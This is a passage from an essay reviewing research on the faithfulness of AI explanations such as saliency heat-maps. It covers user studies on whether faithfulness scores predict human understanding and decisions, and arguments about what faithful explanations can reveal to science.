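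Baer and colleagues made the experiment more precise by deciding the labels themselves instead of using a model, so they knew the correct explanation. "Correctness" here means overlap with a known region, which removal tests don't measure, so a developer cannot convert a comprehensiveness score into a correctness score. Real explainers also make mistakes other than pointing slightly to one side. Because every group saw heat-maps, the experiment cannot show whether the 70% heat-maps were merely useless or made people worse at the task by drawing their attention away from the bump.

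### Do faithfulness scores predict what people learn?

Studies of real explainers have found no clear link between an explainer's automatic scores and how well people do with its explanations. The largest, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), taught 1,150 people to predict the outputs of image classifiers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and heat-maps, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without heat-maps. A comparison group trained without heat-maps, and a control group trained with heat-maps from a method that highlights eye-catching parts of a photograph without using the classifier.

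In the first of three tasks, a classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. Heat-maps helped a lot here. By the last session, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84% of the classifier's outputs correctly, compared with 63% for people who had trained without heat-maps. In the second task, on the leaves of two plant families, three of the six explainers helped modestly. In the third, a classifier often confused two species of fox, and no explainer helped.

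Colin and colleagues then compared each explainer's usefulness with its score on the deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first. Explainers with better scores tended, if anything, to be less useful, and some of the least useful had some of the best scores.

Colin and colleagues also offer an explanation for the failure on the foxes. A heat-map shows which parts of an image influence a classifier, but not which features of those parts matter. If it highlights a fox's ears, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier is responding to their shape, their size or something else. They found that heat-maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. A perfectly faithful heat-map would have the same problem, so people needed a different kind of explanation rather than a heat-map with a better faithfulness score.

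In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three explainers in a study of 166 graduates in information and communication technology. For each of 12 classes, participants saw heat-maps for three photographs from that class and estimated how often the classifier was right about it.

| Explainer | Average error of people's estimates | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) |
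|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 0.127 | 0.901 | 0.734 |
| Guided Backprop | 20.3 points | 0.069 | 0.850 | 0.830 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 0.128 | 0.874 | 0.486 |

The last three columns are tests of faithfulness. Guided Backprop did best on two of them, but people made significantly better estimates with Grad-CAM. Participants' satisfaction and trust were about the same for all three explainers, so an opinion survey would not have revealed the difference.

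Kares and colleagues also tested, for each explainer separately, whether people made better estimates for classes where its heat-maps had better faithfulness scores. Three explainers and three tests of faithfulness gave nine comparisons. Better scores went with better estimates in two comparisons and with worse estimates in two, and the other five showed no significant relation. Even the significant results are shaky, because they rest on only 12 classes and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not for some classes being harder for everyone.

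Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 laypeople judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. People's accuracy correlated at most weakly (0.22 or less) with three automatic scores for heat-maps. These scores measure how well a heat-map matches a box someone drew around the object, so a faithful heat-map of the husky classifier would score poorly because it would highlight the snow. The result is a good reason not to choose explainers by their overlap with such boxes, but it is not evidence about faithfulness.

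### Why the results differ

Baer and colleagues found that correctness matters. The studies of real explainers found that it doesn't, but they tested whether faithfulness scores matter, and a score may be a poor measure of faithfulness. In Kares and colleagues' study, different tests ranked different explainers best. Guided Backprop won two of those tests, yet its heat-maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. Scores from a poor test may not predict how well people do, even if faithfulness itself matters to them.

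The explainers' outputs also look different. Grad-CAM colours broad areas, Guided Backprop mostly traces edges, and LIME cuts out whole sections of the picture. People may have done better with Grad-CAM because its heat-maps are easier to read, and that advantage could easily outweigh a small difference in faithfulness. Baer and colleagues kept the appearance of their heat-maps the same and varied correctness over a wide range.

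The tasks also matter. Someone who can recognise the animal in a photograph has a good idea of which pictures a classifier will get right, whatever the heat-map shows, but nobody has similar intuitions about where a random line will have a meaningful bump.

One of Colin and colleagues' results supports this reading. On the husky task, people who trained with any of the six real explainers did better than a control group who trained with heat-maps that ignored the classifier. The same was true on the leaves task, but the difference was smaller. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the control group did slightly worse than people without heat-maps on two of the tasks and slightly better on the leaves task.

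Large differences in faithfulness therefore seem to affect what people learn, while small differences in test scores seem to predict it poorly. This supports using a faithfulness check to reject explainers that badly misdescribe the model, but it gives little support to ranking the explainers that pass and testing only the top two on users. In Kares and colleagues' study, a developer who kept only the explainer with the best deletion score would have discarded the one that helped people most.

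A faithful explanation is not enough for people to understand a model, since many people learned nothing from fully correct heat-maps. Whether faithfulness is necessary depends on what counts as understanding. People can learn to predict a model from an explanation that misdescribes it, as they could with the imaginary system that highlighted punctuation whenever the classifier was wrong. But if understanding means having a true account of how the model works, people cannot get it by believing a false one and would need another way, such as experimenting with the model.

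### Do false explanations lead to worse decisions?

Many users want a model's help in making a good decision and have no interest in predicting what the model will do. Several experiments have tested what happens when the explanation they get is plainly wrong.

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues asked 136 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was right about six of the birds. Its advice came with either a written explanation or three similar photographs from its training data. Some explanations were incorrect, meaning they didn't fit the AI's answer. For example, the three photographs might show a different species from the one the AI had named.

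| Type of explanation | Non-experts' accuracy with correct explanations | Non-experts' accuracy with incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |

People who knew a lot about birds were better protected. Even with incorrect explanations, they did better than the AI did alone.

But correct explanations could also mislead experts. Morrison and colleagues looked at cases where an expert had identified the bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer. Experts kept their own answer 57% of the time when the accompanying photographs were incorrect, but only 29% of the time when the photographs were correct. Three photographs of the species the AI had named probably made its mistake look well supported, while photographs of other birds were a sign that something had gone wrong. Written explanations did not have this effect.

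The results are only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because an explanation counted as "correct" if it matched the AI's answer. Three photographs of the species the AI named would count as correct even if the AI had chosen that species because of the branch the bird was sitting on.

Two other experiments found harm. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave people accurate advice on logic puzzles together with misleading explanations, and found that the explanations influenced them. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, both while they had the AI's help and when they later worked alone. The later harm suggests that they had learned a wrong way to tell the styles apart. It is easy to overlook because most experiments end when the help does.

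Baer and colleagues point out that all three experiments compared correct explanations with obviously incorrect ones, and measured people's decisions instead of their understanding of the AI. A silly explanation might simply have led people to reject good advice. The experiments show that bad enough explanations make people's decisions worse, but not how much a developer would gain by replacing a fairly faithful explainer with a slightly more faithful one.

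People can make some decisions about as well with explanations that don't involve the model. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to decide whether a label fitted a photograph. Some of the heat-maps they tested came from a separate program that finds the main object in a photograph without using the classifier. With these, people judged 72.1% of the labels for everyday objects correctly, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM and 73.9% for another explainer, and the differences were not significant. Someone who knows what a lorikeet looks like can do this task without knowing how the classifier works.

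Expertise did not make heat-maps much more useful. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who saw Grad-CAM heat-maps were right 68% of the time, and the six who saw similar photographs from the training data were right 77% of the time. The result is only a hint because the sample was so small, but it agrees with a 2024 review, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, which found that other types of explanation usually outperformed heat-maps. The review also cites a study in which heat-maps improved diagnostic accuracy only when shown with the AI's predictions and scores.

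Fraud analysts at Feedzai, the best example of professionals doing their real job, did not make better decisions when they were given explanations. Those explanations may have been false, but true ones might not have helped either. An analyst has to decide whether a purchase is fraudulent, and a list of the features that raised the model's score may only repeat what the analyst can already see in the purchase record.

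So people can decide well with unfaithful explanations and may get no help from faithful ones. Faithfulness matters much more when the decision is about the model itself. The law students deciding whether a bail model should be used needed to know that it relied on race, and they could not have learned this from being good at judging defendants. The same goes for an engineer who has to fix the husky classifier, or a rejected applicant who will spend a year correcting whatever reason the lender gives.

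### Can a faithful explanation teach us about the world?

Scientists sometimes train a model because they want to learn about the thing it predicts. They might train a network to recognise a disease, use an explainer to see which features the network relies on, and conclude that those features matter to the disease. This would have worked in Baer and colleagues' experiment, because the simulated AI always followed the true rule. But a real model may be right for the wrong reasons or simply wrong, and a faithful explanation will still describe only the model's reasons. For example, the explanation showing that the classifier used the word "Posting" to recognise messages about atheism was probably true of the classifier, but nobody could learn anything about atheists from it.

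Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explainers would not solve this problem. Scientists test whether a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison shows whether the model reaches its predictions the way nature produces the outcomes.

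Their first case is the networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heat-maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the small markers that show radiologists which side is left. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the networks could predict the label from details of how each source made its images. According to Oh and Jin, the networks lost about half of their performance at new hospitals.

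The heat-maps were faithful, but they highlighted markers and lungs in the same way. Only a reader who already knew that the markers have nothing to do with the disease could dismiss them. The heat-maps also highlighted the outline of the heart, and a reader who knew little about COVID-19 could easily have taken that for a medical discovery.

Testing at new hospitals exposed these shortcuts, but it would miss Oh and Jin's second case. Suppose sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones when they are X-rayed. At every hospital, a network that recognises the position will then make the same predictions as one that recognises the disease. To tell the two networks apart, researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient in a healthy patient's position. They could produce one by editing an image, or look for a ward that puts every patient in the same position. Both approaches require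 knowledge of the disease, or of how hospitals take X-rays, that does not come from the model.

In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no shortcuts. The networks that add numbers by the Clock and Pizza methods are an example. Suppose scientists want to know how a sealed machine does this kind of addition, and it uses the Clock method. They could train a Pizza network that predicts every one of the machine's answers. A faithful explanation of that network would describe averaging two points, which the machine never does. If they had trained a Clock network instead, the explanation would also have been true of the machine, but only by luck, because accuracy and faithfulness would have been perfect with either network.

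Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation could be true of the world if scientists build what they know about causes into the model, so that it has to work as the world does. But the scientists would not discover that part of the structure by explaining the model, because they would have put it there themselves. Any details they left open could still differ from reality.

The argument is a convincing case that faithfulness and accuracy aren't enough, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless to science. If an accurate model relies on a feature, that is good evidence that the feature helps predict the outcome in data like the test data. It can also suggest a cause to investigate. Oh and Jin accept explanations as a source of hypotheses if other theory or evidence supports them or an experiment can test them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic and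 holds that even simplified explanations can give scientific insight if scientists keep track of where the explanations depart from the model.

An unfaithful explanation can still lead to a correct hypothesis. If an explainer wrongly reports that a network relies on a certain protein, an experiment may still show that the protein causes the disease. But the network's accuracy would have given scientists no reason to run that experiment, because the network never used the protein. An explainer that favours plausible features would be worse. On the chest X-rays, it would have highlighted the lungs and left out the markers, giving doctors a false account of the network and less reason to test it at another hospital.
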